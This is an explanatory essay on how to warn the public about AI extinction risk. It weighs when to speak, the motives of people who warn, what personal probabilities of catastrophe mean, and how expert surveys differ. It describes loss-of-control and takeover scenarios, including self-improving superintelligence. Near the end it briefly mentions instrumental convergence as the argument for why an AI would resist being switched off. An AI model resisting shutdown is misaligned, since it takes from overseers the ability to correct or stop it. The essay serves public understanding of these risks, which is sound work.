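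Jonas reached this rule by thinking about gambling. He argued that individuals may bet their own money or even their own lives, but nobody may bet the existence of humanity, because people who never agreed to the bet would also lose everything. Acting on a mistaken prediction of success can end humanity, while heeding a mistaken prediction of disaster delays a benefit. Jonas also defended people who raise false alarms. He thought it would be unjust to mock them when the disaster doesn't happen, because they predict it in order to prevent it.

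Jonas's rule guides decisions and doesn't make the worse prognosis more probable, so a speaker who accepts it should still say "could" where the evidence supports only "could". Someone who believes there is a 2% chance of extinction can use the rule to argue for stopping AI development, but can't honestly tell people that they will probably die.

The rule also gives little guidance when every option has a terrible worst case. Coxon wrote that Anthropic's staff believe a less responsible developer would build superintelligence if they stopped. They use that bad prognosis to justify continuing. Someone else might fear that a long halt would leave the world without treatments for the next pandemic. Forecasters still have to compare how likely and how permanent each disaster is, which requires the kind of evidence the rule seemed to make unnecessary.

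### Reasons to hold back

Bioethicist Nancy Jecker argues that extinction gets too much attention. She and her colleagues made the case in a paper in the *Journal of Medical Ethics*, which the University of Washington summarized in a press release, *Sky-is-falling scenarios distract from risks AI poses today*. They argue that tech leaders and the reporters who quote them dominate the discussion with distant disasters, which takes attention away from biased hiring and parole algorithms, AI-generated child sexual abuse material, exploited workers and misinformation, as well as from the benefits of AI in medicine. Jecker says that most people in the industry don't have to worry about an algorithm denying them a loan because of their sex or a disability.

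Jecker's point about who leads the discussion of AI is stronger than her point that talk of catastrophe draws attention away from present harms. Hoes and Gilardi's experiments did not find that reading about catastrophe consistently makes individuals care less about present harms. Jecker and her colleagues cite a finding that the tech industry produced 71% more publications on AI ethics than academics did between 2014 and 2022. This is evidence of who was writing, but not that anyone ignored a biased algorithm as a result. Jecker wants risk assessments to include the harms people suffer today, as they do for nuclear weapons and climate change, and she doesn't ask anyone to stay silent about catastrophe.

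Fear is a more direct harm, and it also affects people who can't do anything about the danger. Forlini describes a friend, a local arts and culture reporter, who asked her what to do about "the impending AI apocalypse". Coxon's thread had no answer for this person, because it appealed to researchers at AI companies. He could have written to them privately, but they already knew, and politicians might have paid less attention if their voters had not been alarmed. His public warning therefore used the fear of many people who had no part to play. That is easier to defend than frightening people for someone else's benefit, because their own lives were at stake, but a speaker who relies on people's fear should tell them how they can help.

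Warnings might also strengthen the companies that cause the danger. Marcus argues that a decade of such talk has brought the leading AI companies more money and power, because investors conclude that a technology able to kill everyone must be worth a lot. His argument has some historical support, since worry about extinction helped motivate several founders of these companies. But revenue also attracts investors, so it's hard to say how much of the money came because of the warnings.

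### When the people warning are building the danger

The computer scientist Cal Newport calls AI companies' warnings "doom trolling". His *Dear AI Companies* compares Anthropic to a car maker that publishes a glossy report saying its trucks may soon burst into flames, then says it can't do anything about it because less cautious manufacturers exist. Newport argues that if the companies believe their warnings, they should stop at once and devote all their resources to stopping everyone else. If they don't, he says, they are "laundering the anxiety of millions" to enrich a few shareholders.

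Others suspect a commercial motive. Dame Wendy Hall, a computer scientist who advises the United Nations, told the BBC that some of the September messages could be "PR and marketing" ahead of the companies' stock market listings. International Business Times Australia's *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits as Safety Lead Puts Over 10% Odds* also reports that she pleaded with investors not to put money into a company with such values. Hamiel's *Human Extinction and the AI Psychosis Factory* (2026) calls extinction talk a "humble brag", a boast about how powerful the product is. He finds it telling that the companies did not try to rebut Coxon.

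The theory doesn't fit Coxon well. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that he left two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested, although he still held equity in OpenAI. The theory also doesn't explain why Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells the chips that AI runs on, condemned predictions of armageddon as irresponsible. Hall's plea suggests another difficulty, since a warning that drives investors away is poor marketing. Some executives may still exaggerate for gain. But listeners can't tell whether a warning is true by guessing at motives, because a company with money at stake may still be telling the truth.

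Newport's dilemma also leaves out the many AI developers who say that the danger is real but that somebody worse would take over if they stopped. They may be wrong, or may believe this because it is convenient for people paid to build AI. But if so, they do wrong by building the technology, and keeping quiet about the danger would add to that wrong. Newport asks the companies to explain what their tools are good for and affirm that they have no intention of causing existential damage. A company that expects a 10% chance of catastrophe would mislead the public by offering only that reassurance.

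A reader commenting on Newport's post drew a comparison with fossil fuel companies, which knew in the 1970s that their products posed grave risks and went to great lengths to conceal this. Most people would now say the companies should have spoken up, even if they had kept drilling. Disclosure would have let governments act sooner, but it would not have excused the drilling.

Employees who want to warn the public may also be bound by agreements not to criticise their company. In May 2024, reporters revealed that OpenAI had pressed departing staff to sign such agreements or risk losing shares they had already earned. The company then said it would drop the practice. In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They asked companies not to enforce such agreements against people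 who raise safety concerns, to let staff raise concerns anonymously with the board, regulators and an independent body, and to allow open criticism. They also asked companies not to retaliate against employees who publish confidential information about risks after other channels have failed. The signatories argued that ordinary whistleblower laws weren't enough because these mostly cover illegal conduct, and much of what worried them was legal. California has since passed a law that protects some employees who report catastrophic risks.

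The last of those requests bears on a common complaint about Coxon. Forlini faulted him for offering no emails, screenshots or examples of a decision that went wrong, and the journalist Taylor Lorenz accused him of "vagueposting and fomenting fear". But confidentiality agreements usually forbid employees to publish that kind of evidence, so warnings from employees bound by them will tend to be vague. According to Hindustan Times' *The Anonymous Math Geek Who Quit Anthropic*, Coxon rejects the label of whistleblower because he revealed no secrets and only said in public what researchers discuss in private.

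### Keeping a bleak conclusion to oneself

After Coxon's thread, so many employees of AI companies agreed with him that Zeteo, a news site, asked what had taken them so long. Some had spoken before, and the heads of the largest companies had signed the 2023 statement on extinction. Others may have feared for their jobs or thought that no one would listen. People often keep an unpopular belief to themselves until they see others admit to it, and then many speak at once. That explains the timing but doesn't settle whether they were wrong to wait.

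Two readers of Yudkowsky's work have disputed a similar question on a web forum. One understood from a podcast interview that Yudkowsky had realised in 2015 that he had no workable plan for alignment, and had not shared this until 2022. This reader did not blame Yudkowsky, because nobody is obliged to publish predictions about extinction and his institute had a policy of keeping information private by default. But the reader also thought that someone who had given the institute more than $100,000 could still feel grief and anger. The other reader said there was nothing to disclose, since Yudkowsky had never claimed to have a workable plan.

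The exchange doesn't show what Yudkowsky believed in 2015, and having no plan yet is different from expecting to fail. But the claim that nobody has to share grim predictions is too broad. A private person who concludes that humanity is doomed has no duty to tell anyone, unless other people are relying on that person's judgement. A donor deciding whether to give, or a recruit about to move across the world for a job, would want to know if the head of the project thinks it will probably fail. Letting them go ahead on a more hopeful assumption takes advantage of their ignorance.

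Softening is worse than silence in this respect. An executive who declines to discuss extinction leaves the public uninformed, but one who privately fears it and tells reporters that everything is under control gives them a false belief. There are decent reasons to delay or omit something, such as checking an argument with critics before publishing it or withholding a dangerous technical detail, but they don't justify a reassurance that the speaker doesn't believe.

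### Questions to answer before speaking

Before warning the public, a speaker can check what the forecast is based on. In *When an AI Warning Becomes a Deadline for Human Extinction*, the physicist and science communicator Edwar Davila Montenegro (2026) asks editors to say near the start whether a claim rests on a laboratory result, an expert's judgement or a hypothetical scenario. Speakers can apply the same distinction to their own claims. Hamiel advises asking anyone who predicts extinction how it would happen. He cites a report by the research organisation RAND, which could not show in any scenario that AI would definitely threaten extinction, but could not rule it out. Many things can't be ruled out, so a speaker with no stronger evidence has little reason to alarm anyone.

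One consideration is whether the warning will tell the audience anything new. Coxon told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but was worried about what the pressure to race would do later. His statement that neither company was acting responsibly was therefore a judgement about the race, and it gave outsiders little to investigate. An employee who could describe one skipped safety test would give a regulator something specific to investigate. Someone who reposts the thread without comment only increases how often people see it.

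In Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026), the editors admitted that the warnings were vague and "impossible to validate or appraise", but published them because they thought that members of Congress and officials in the relevant agencies, in particular, should know what AI's creators feared. A speaker with the same aim could also brief those officials directly, with more technical detail than fits in a post on X.

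Coxon proposed a temporary ban in the sixth of his seven messages, but most people who heard about the thread probably heard only the third. A speaker who wants the public to press for a law should make that request in the same sentence as the threat, or in the next one.

People who warn the public should consider what they stand to gain, including attention as well as money. Coxon had hardly any public profile before September and soon had almost 300,000 followers, and a warning can also bring book sales, donations or a new job. Davila Montenegro recommends disclosing relevant interests without treating them as proof that a warning is insincere. People who decide to keep quiet should also consider what they gain, since an employee who says nothing usually keeps a salary and shares.

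## Stating a personal probability of catastrophe

Jacob Coxon's thread contained no probability of catastrophe, but Evan Hubinger's reply did. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) describes the warning as far more explosive once Hubinger had backed it. Anyone who warns the public therefore has to choose whether to include a number, and listeners need to know what such a number means.

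### What the number means

Hubinger's 10% is a subjective probability, a measure of how strongly one person expects something to happen. It is not a frequency, like the share of drivers who crash in a year, because humanity has never encountered a superintelligence. Someone who gives extinction a 10% chance should expect it as strongly as they would expect to draw the one red ball from a bag of ten balls without looking.

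A personal probability of catastrophe is hard to prove wrong. If one person puts the risk of human extinction by 2036 at 10% and another puts it at 0.1%, both expect humanity to survive, so its survival would be little evidence of which of them judged better. If humanity did go extinct, nobody would be left to compare the forecasts.

Listeners instead have to check what event the forecast covers and by what date. Dario Amodei told Axios in 2025 that there was a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly", and the site lists this beside Geoffrey Hinton's earlier estimate of 10% to 20% for extinction. Amodei's figure is higher, but he may have been counting disasters that most people would survive, so it doesn't show that he was more worried than Hinton. The date matters too, because a 10% risk by 2036 is much more urgent than a 10% risk by 2100.

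The conditions behind a forecast are easier to overlook. A reader of the newsletter AI as Normal Technology illustrated this with an asteroid. If astronomers were sure they could deflect one heading for Earth, the chance of extinction would be close to zero, but it would be a mistake to cancel the mission for that reason. We can work out what an asteroid would do if nobody acted, but it's hard to say what "doing nothing" about AI would be, because companies already try to make their systems controllable as part of making a product people will buy. Two forecasters may both say 10% even though one assumes that companies carry on as they are and the other has allowed for governments stepping in.

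Listeners also need to know what the number is based on. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor describe three kinds of basis in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, a July 2024 essay in AI as Normal Technology. Insurers estimate a driver's risk from past accidents among similar drivers, a group statisticians call a reference class. Astronomers combine a record of thousands of small impacts with physics to estimate the chance of a large one. For AI extinction, forecasters have neither a reference class nor a reliable theory, so they rely on judgement.

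A single figure also hides how unsure its author is about each step leading to the disaster. In the contest essay *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, Bates gave a best estimate of about 1.6% for the probability of a catastrophe from out-of-control AI, but warned that "means are misleading" when the probabilities of the separate steps are so uncertain.

### Three statements from September 2026

Hubinger wrote that he and his colleagues believed AI could kill all humans, and added, "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade". The deadline is clear, but ">10%" is only a minimum, so he might have meant 11% or 60%. The word "could" is also ambiguous. He probably meant the chance that AI kills everyone, and most people read him that way. Taken literally, though, his words might refer to the chance that somebody builds an AI capable of killing everyone, which is higher.

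Hubinger said in a follow-up that current models pose a "low" risk, International Business Times Australia reports. He was worried about superintelligence arising from recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems repeatedly design better ones. That matters to a frightened reader, because it means he isn't afraid of the chatbot on their phone. It also means his figure depends on systems nobody has built yet. He didn't say whether he was assuming that the companies would keep racing, and MyJoyOnline, a Ghanaian news site, pointed out that he didn't explain how AI would wipe people out.

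News reports left out some of this. The headline of CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* (2026) omitted the ten-year period. Maxwell (2026), in *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’*, kept the period in the headline but dropped "more than". The article's summary also added the condition "without proper safeguards", which Hubinger had not attached to his figure. Financial Express' *‘AI could kill all humans’* was more careful and said the figure was Hubinger's own view, not an official Anthropic estimate.

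Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize in 2024 for his work on machine learning, appeared on the BBC's *Newsnight* on 9 September. The presenter, Victoria Derbyshire, asked whether he shared Hubinger's view that the risk over the next ten years was above 10%. According to NDTV Profit's *'10% Doesn't Seem Unreasonable'* (2026), he said that "nobody knows how to estimate it" but that 10% seemed "not an unreasonable estimate". When he confirmed this at her request, she replied, "Wow… oh my God."

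Derbyshire had supplied the number, and people who are asked to judge a number tend to stay close to it. Hinton might also have accepted 5% or 20% as reasonable. His 10% therefore doesn't independently confirm Hubinger's, although the two look like agreement when a newspaper prints them together. He was firmer in rejecting an estimate of only 1%, which he called silly, according to 凤凰网's *“AI教父”辛顿：AI灾难越来越近，10%概率灭掉人类不是危言耸听* (2026), a Chinese report on the interview. In the same account, he said he used to expect the danger in 30 to 50 years, later in 10 to 20, and now perhaps in ten or fewer.

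It sounds odd to rule out 1% while saying that nobody can estimate the risk. Hinton's reason was that people have never created beings that may soon be smarter than they are. That is a good reason to be cautious and not assume the risk is tiny, but it is a weaker reason to choose any particular percentage.

Amodei declined to give a single figure when CNN's Anderson Cooper interviewed him a few days later. Hindustan Times' *Could AI kill humans?* quotes him as saying that he used to talk in "unconditional probabilities", but that a 10% chance "sounds like it's a roll of the dice". He said instead that the chance of something going wrong depends on what the industry does. It is "very low" if the industry takes the right paths, but could be higher than 10% if it takes the wrong one. If the industry goes too slowly, he thinks the wrong people will end up in charge of the technology, which would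 make the chance "very high".

This answer tells listeners that the outcome depends on what people do, which the bare number leaves out. But Amodei didn't say how likely the industry is to take each path, and without that nobody can tell how worried he is. For two paths, the overall risk is

p = w × (risk on the wrong path) + (1 − w) × (risk on the right path)

where w is the chance of taking the wrong path. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the risk is 30% on the wrong path and 1% on the right one. If the wrong path has a 20% chance, the overall risk is about 7%. If it has an 80% chance, the overall risk is about 24%. A chief executive who expects the second could truthfully give the same answer as one who expects the first.

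Amodei said that the overall chance was "not all that high", but he gave no deadline, and "something going wrong" is much vaguer than extinction. His division of the options into a right path and dangerous ones is also a policy argument, since the right path is roughly the one that he and his company propose. Someone who wants to halt AI development altogether would not accept that going too slowly is dangerous.

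### How a ten-year figure became a forecast for 2030

A column in The Irish Times asked why anyone should invest in a pension when there was a "more than 10 per cent chance" of everybody being killed before the next football World Cup, in 2030. It credited this forecast to a "whistleblower" at Anthropic, but the forecast combined claims by two researchers, neither of whom had made it. The number came from Hubinger, who still worked at Anthropic and had given it for a ten-year period. The date came from Coxon, who had written, without giving a probability, that AI's developers thought it "could kill us all by the end of the decade".

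The columnist was half joking, but the change in the risk was large. Take the lowest figure Hubinger's words allow, exactly 10% over ten years, and suppose that the danger is the same every year. If r is the yearly risk, then humanity's chance of surviving all ten years is

(1 − r)^10 = 0.9

which makes r about 1.05%. From 9 September 2026 to the end of 2030 is about 4.3 years, so the risk over that period is

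1 − 0.9^(4.3/10) ≈ 4.4%

The risk by the start of the World Cup in June 2030 is about 3.9%, so the column's version more than doubled it. At a constant rate, a 10% risk by the end of 2030 would imply a risk of about 22% over ten years.

The constant rate is an assumption, and it doesn't fit Hubinger's own remarks. If today's models pose little risk and the danger comes from systems that don't exist yet, the first years should be safer than the later ones. With no risk for two years and a constant risk for the next eight, the figure for the end of 2030 falls to about 3%. But some of his colleagues seem to expect the decisive moment sooner. Coxon told Wired that people at Anthropic called the next year or two "crunch time for humanity". Someone who agreed with them might put nearly the whole ten-year risk before 2030. Only Hubinger can say how his 10% is spread over the decade, so a journalist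 should either print his original deadline or state the assumption behind any conversion.

The Chinese report on Hinton made a similar mistake in reverse by attributing the ten-year figure of more than 10% to Coxon. Readers who later heard that Coxon had said "by the end of the decade" could easily have combined that date with the figure themselves.

### Reasons to publish a number

Numbers can be garbled when people repeat them, but words can be too vague. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark's phrase "non-zero chance", reported in NDTV's *Anthropic Co-Founder Warns There Is 'Non-Zero Chance' AI Could Kill Everyone*, fits a risk of one in a billion as well as it fits 99%. Paul Christiano, who used to lead alignment work at OpenAI, wrote in a post that he saw "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control in the very near term, according to Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic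 researcher’s human extinction warning*. Two people could both agree with that while one had 2% in mind and the other 40%. The CIA analyst Richards Heuer described an exercise in which 23 NATO officers assigned percentages to phrases of this kind, and their answers for a single phrase often differed widely.

Stating a number makes this disagreement clear and gives people something to challenge. Suppose one person puts the risk at 10% and another at one in a million, and both also estimate the chance of a smaller event, such as an AI-run cyberattack that shuts down a country's power grid. If the first says 80%, the second says 1%, and the attack happens, the second has more to explain. Numbers also show when people change their minds. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the combined estimate that Russia would invade Ukraine before 2023 rose from 34% in mid-December 2021 to 70% on 11 February,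 about two weeks before the invasion. The forecasts were useful to anyone following them, even though no earlier event was quite like the invasion.

Axios attributes the panic of September 2026 to millions of people discovering that researchers routinely discuss the odds of extinction. Coxon had told the public that insiders were afraid, but not how afraid. Hubinger told them roughly how high one senior researcher thought the odds of extinction were, which outsiders can't learn from a statement like "we take safety seriously". Gaydio, a British radio station, reported that Darren Jones, a former chief secretary to Keir Starmer, cited Hubinger's comments that week in a letter to Andy Burnham calling for a new multinational treaty on AI.

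### Reasons to distrust it

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a government that restricts people's freedom owes them a justification, and that an expert's feeling that the risk is about 10% is not one. They call subjective probabilities of extinction feelings dressed up as numbers. But they don't ask forecasters to stop publishing, and they accept that a company may use such estimates for its own decisions.

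Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a good record in other areas doesn't solve the problem. Someone who predicts elections well would not persuade you that aliens will land next year. Forecasts of rare events are even harder to check. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event they are asked about, except that one of them never gives a probability below 1%. That forecaster badly exaggerates one-in-a-million risks, but such events almost never happen and the penalty for saying 1% is tiny. Under a common scoring rule, it would take something like a hundred million forecasts to show that the other forecaster was better. By the formula in their footnote, it would still take around ten thousand if the first forecaster never went below 10%.

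Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the published estimates are too high. People who believe that AI will change the world are more likely to go into AI research, where they hear the belief repeated. In the AI safety community, they argue, a high p(doom) can be a way to show commitment. Listeners then misread the numbers. Lina Khan, who chaired the US Federal Trade Commission at the time, described herself as a techno-optimist because her p(doom) was only 15%, a risk that Narayanan and Kapoor consider about a thousand times too high for that label. They think experts express vague fears as precise-looking numbers, and policymakers then take only a vague fear from them.

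The essay drew hostile replies. The *Doom Debates* podcast episode *P(Doom) Estimates Shouldn't Inform Policy??* (2024) accused the two of misunderstanding Bayesian reasoning, in which a probability expresses a degree of belief and so needs no record of similar events. That doesn't quite answer their argument, because they agree that people can assign probabilities to unique events. They object that these particular probabilities are based on too little evidence to justify a law.

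Aryeh Englander's reply is more damaging. In a comment on the newsletter, then called AI Snake Oil, he asked whether the uncertainty is a problem for both sides. Narayanan and Kapoor say that restricting AI development is unnecessary and would probably increase the risk, but it's hard to see how they know that if nobody can estimate the risk. They do recommend policies that help even if the risk is negligible. Englander was happy with these, but he wanted policies that also help if the risk is high.

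The critics are right that Hubinger's figure is not very reliable as a measurement, but governments don't always need a measurement. If a country would refuse to run a 1% risk of extinction for the sake of faster AI, the difference between 5% and 20% matters little to its decision. It would still need to know whether the risk is closer to 5% or to one in a million, and on that question people have to be persuaded by the reasons behind the number.

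Carissa Véliz, a philosopher at the University of Oxford and the author of *Prophecy* (April 2026), has a broader complaint about predictions. In a TED talk that Institute for Ethics in AI (2026) describes, she argued that they are often instruments of power that help bring about what they foretell. She told The Irish Times that forecasts are "wishful" guesses, since what we want influences what we expect. She thinks the attention and panic around grim AI forecasts increase the danger, because frightened people freeze or hand power to whoever promises safety.

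People's wishes could bias their estimates in either direction. Those who build AI would presumably like the risk to be low, though some may enjoy thinking that their work decides the fate of the world. Panic could also lead to careful regulation instead of surrender, and a forecast of extinction can prompt people to prevent it. Véliz is more convincing when she points out that most of the risk falls on people who don't make the decisions. In her book, she also writes that the estimates of practised forecasters, which are far lower than Hubinger's, are probably nearer the truth, though she thinks everybody is clueless.

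A number also gains authority from the person who gives it. Axios compares Hubinger's statement to Boeing's head of safety telling passengers before take-off that the next generation of aircraft has a one-in-ten chance of ending in catastrophe. It explains that 10% can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty inside a laboratory, but people outside hear a safety alarm. An aircraft engineer's figure would come from tests and failure records, and Hubinger has no equivalent. His job gives him special knowledge of one step, whether engineers can currently align a superintelligence. It gives him much less insight into whether governments will intervene or how a species of eight billion might die out, but his title makes the whole estimate sound expert.

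### How to word a forecast

Here is a bad statement: "There's a 10% chance AI kills us all." Compare this one, from an imaginary researcher:

"If companies keep building more capable AI at today's pace and no government steps in, I think there's about a one in ten chance that AI will have killed everyone by the end of 2036. That's my own judgement. Nobody has the data to calculate it, and I could believe 3% or 25%. I'm worried about systems that improve themselves faster than we can check them, not the AI you can use today. They worry me because my team still can't reliably tell what a model is aiming for. If we learned to do that, I'd halve my estimate. I'd like the law to require outside testing before anyone builds such a system."

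The first sentence contains the event, the deadline and the conditions because editors will probably cut the rest. The range is there to discourage people from treating 10% as a measurement, although a careless headline writer could still quote only the 25%. The remark about her team's work gives other researchers a claim they can dispute, and explains why people should listen to her in particular. She might only have time for the first two sentences in a short television interview, but those would still be far better than the bad version.

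Anyone repeating her number should name her and make clear that it is one researcher's personal estimate, so that others don't report it as what "scientists say".

### Declining to give a number

Some speakers have no stable number to report. If a researcher would say 5% on Monday and 20% on Friday, an interviewer who presses for a figure will get one that is falsely precise, and people may quote it for years. Hinton could have stopped at "nobody knows how to estimate it" and explained why he was worried anyway. A speaker who does have a number, and relies on it in private, would mislead people by saying that nobody knows.

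A warning can be informative without a percentage. Christiano wrote that if people build superintelligence without more robust alignment, "I expect we will permanently lose control of it", and that most people could then die. Listeners learn what he fears, on what condition, and that he is surer about the loss of control than about the deaths. Yudkowsky and Soares state their whole case as a conditional in the title *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* (2026) describes Yudkowsky as rejecting "a polite percentage". Narayanan and Kapoor strongly disagree with the one-sentence 2023 statement on extinction, but still called it "admirably blunt" for making its claim without any pretense of measurement.

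A speaker can also say, "I can't give you a figure, but the risk is higher than I think anyone should be allowed to take." This commits the speaker to a position that people can argue with. A teacher or journalist with no special knowledge has even less reason to give a personal probability, since it would be another guess, and people who trust them might give it too much weight.

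## Conveying uncertainty and expert disagreement

Evan Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% was one of many. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) reports that Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put the risk of extinction at about 50% in the same month, without giving a timeframe. Someone who hears only one number can't tell whether most experts would agree with it. Surveys help because researchers ask many people the same question, but typical answers range from well under 1% to 10%.

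### Who answered, and what they said

The best-known disagreement comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022, just before ChatGPT appeared, and published in 2023. It recruited 80 specialists in AI, pandemics, nuclear war and other dangers, and 89 superforecasters, people with unusually good records of predicting events such as elections and wars. Participants estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction, defined as fewer than 5,000 people surviving, by 2100. The median (middle) estimate was 0.38% among superforecasters and 3% among specialists.

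In 2023 the institute brought together 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of whom were superforecasters, to find out why they disagreed. Weeks of discussion did little to close the gap. The typical sceptic still put the risk of an existential catastrophe by 2100 at about 0.1%, and the typical worried participant put it at about 20%.

As Narayanan and Kapoor argued, a good forecasting record in other areas can't settle a question like this one. The superforecasters also underestimated how fast AI would improve. According to Longterm Wiki's *XPT (Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament)*, they gave a 2.3% chance that an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and one did that July.

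For its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), the research group AI Impacts contacted people who had published AI research in six leading conferences and journals. About 15% of them took part, 2,778 in all. They gave the probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer to the main version of the question, which had no deadline, was 5%. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, reports that the middle 90% of answers to that version ranged from 0% to 70%.

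Researchers answered the fourth round of the AI Impacts survey in December 2024, before Jacob Coxon's thread, but the results came out in September 2026, so a newspaper reader could easily take them for a reaction to it. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses, about 10% replied, and 1,580 people remained after the organisers removed those invited by mistake. The median answer had doubled to 10%. About a quarter gave 25% or more, and a quarter gave 1% or less, according to the commentator Richard Hanania in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*.

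People who think these numbers are too high often cite a survey in which only 3% of AI researchers named extinction as their top worry. It is sometimes called *Nature*'s survey because the journal covered it in April 2026, but a team at University College London carried it out. O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) report in *What are AI researchers worried about?* that they emailed 99,516 authors in June and July 2024. They analysed 4,260 surveys, about 4% of the number invited, although their stated response rate of 7.6% counts everyone who started. One question was "What one thing most worries you about AI?" Of the 3,718 people who answered it, 3.4%, or roughly 126, named existential risk. Even the most common worry, malicious use, was named by only 10.6%.

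The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports what a panel of experts thought in May and June 2026 about the chance, by 2100, of an AI catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity within a five-year period. Their median estimate was 2% if AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030, and 10% if by then it can match or beat the best humans at mental and physical tasks.

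| Survey | Answers given | Share who replied | What people were asked about | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tournament | June–October 2022 | Invited panel | Extinction by 2100 | Median 0.38% (superforecasters), 3% (specialists) |
| AI Impacts | October 2023 | 15% | Extinction or similar disempowerment, no deadline | Median 5% |
| O’Donovan and colleagues | June–July 2024 | 4% analysed | The one thing that worries them most | 3% named existential risk |
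| AI Impacts | December 2024 | 10% | Extinction or similar disempowerment, no deadline | Median 10% |
| Forecasting Research Institute | May–June 2026 | Standing panel | More than 10% of people killed, by 2100 | Median 2% (slow AI progress), 10% (rapid) |

Two smaller surveys followed the warnings of September 2026. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* describes a poll of 103 AI researchers that the news site Cybernews ran in early October. Thirty per cent found it very plausible that self-improving AI would pose a major risk to humanity within five years, and 8% found it not at all plausible. The Swedish newspaper Svenska Dagbladet asked 50 Nordic researchers and experts about the risk of human extinction or a comparable permanent loss of control before 2050. Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof* reports that three mathematics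 professors in Gothenburg put the risk at 60% to 80%, while others called the evidence very weak and some said nobody knows enough to make an estimate.

### Why averaging these answers doesn't work

These results shouldn't be combined into one figure for the expert view, because the people in these surveys were estimating different events. The superforecasters who gave 0.38% for extinction gave 2.1% for an AI catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of humanity. AI Impacts also counts permanent disempowerment, so a future in which machines rule but everyone survives in comfort might qualify. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts judged that 18 of 24 AI risks had a more than 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030. A loss of $100 billion could count as catastrophic, so this result is less grim than it sounds next to the figures in the table.

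Even small changes in wording affect the answers. In 2023, AI Impacts asked a random group of its respondents about extinction or disempowerment caused specifically by humans' inability to control AI. The median was 10%, twice the figure for the general question, which should have been at least as high because it covers loss of control as well as other causes. Mentioning a mechanism probably made the outcome easier to imagine. In the 2024 round, researchers gave 2042 as the date by which machines would have an even chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than people, but 2098 when asked about automating every occupation.

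Then there is the choice of average. In 2023 the median was 5% but the mean was 16.2%, because some people gave very high answers. If five researchers say 1%, 2%, 5%, 10% and 82%, the median is 5% and the mean is 20%, and four of the five are below the mean. Forecasters sometimes combine estimates by multiplying their odds instead. Suppose a sceptic says 0.1%, which is odds of 1 to 999, and a worried colleague says 20%, which is 1 to 4. The ordinary mean is about 10%. The combined odds are

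√(1/999 × 1/4) ≈ 1/63

or a probability of about 1.6%. The ordinary mean takes seriously the possibility that the worried colleague is simply right, whereas multiplying the odds gives more weight to the sceptic's confidence that the risk is tiny. Both methods are defensible, so "the average expert" can be six times as worried depending on the arithmetic.

Non-response makes all of this less certain. In the 2024 round, 1,489 people answered one of the extinction questions, and 51% of them put the chance at 10% or more. That is about 760 people, or 4% of the addresses AI Impacts had written to. Nobody knows what most of the rest think. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that some AI researchers suspect the 2023 results were biased towards alarm. It also notes that AI Impacts had received money from organisations that promote effective altruism, a movement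 in which many people worry that AI could cause human extinction.

AI Impacts' *FAQ* gives good evidence that worried people are unlikely to have produced the 2023 survey median by replying in greater numbers. The invitation described the topic only as the future of AI progress, and 95% of people who answered any question reached the end, so few can have quit over the questions about extinction. Respondents who had thought little or very little about the social effects of superhuman machines gave the same 5% median as everyone else. But this comparison can't show how the majority who didn't reply differ in other ways. In the 2024 round, staff of the leading AI companies were probably underrepresented because those companies now publish less.

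The self-selection that Narayanan and Kapoor suspect among AI researchers is probably stronger among people who work on safety, since few would spend a career preventing something they thought was a fantasy. In February 2026, organisers of a summit for leaders in existential risk and AI safety surveyed attendees. Among the 59 who agreed to publish their answers, the median estimate of the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 was 25%. Self-selection doesn't discredit them, since they may have chosen this work because they examined the argument and found it sound. Other AI researchers often haven't examined it. Intelligibberish's *Only 3% of AI Researchers Worry About the Apocalypse* (2026) cites a survey by Severin Field in which only 21% of 111 AI experts had heard of instrumental convergence, the forecasters' argument for why an AI would resist being switched off.

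### False balance and "the experts"

False balance means giving opposing views equal weight when one has much stronger support. Maxwell and Jules Boykoff studied leading American newspapers from 1988 to 2002 and found that just over half of the articles in their sample gave roughly equal attention to human and natural causes of global warming, although climate scientists largely agreed that humans were contributing.

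AI researchers have no such agreement, so a programme can invite people from both sides without misleading viewers. It does mislead them if it pairs a guest who is sure that everyone will die with one who calls the idea science fiction, and lets viewers assume that experts divide into these two groups. Half of the researchers who answered in December 2024 gave figures between 1% and 25%, and neither guest would represent their view. A better programme would also invite someone who thinks disaster is unlikely but still wants stricter rules.

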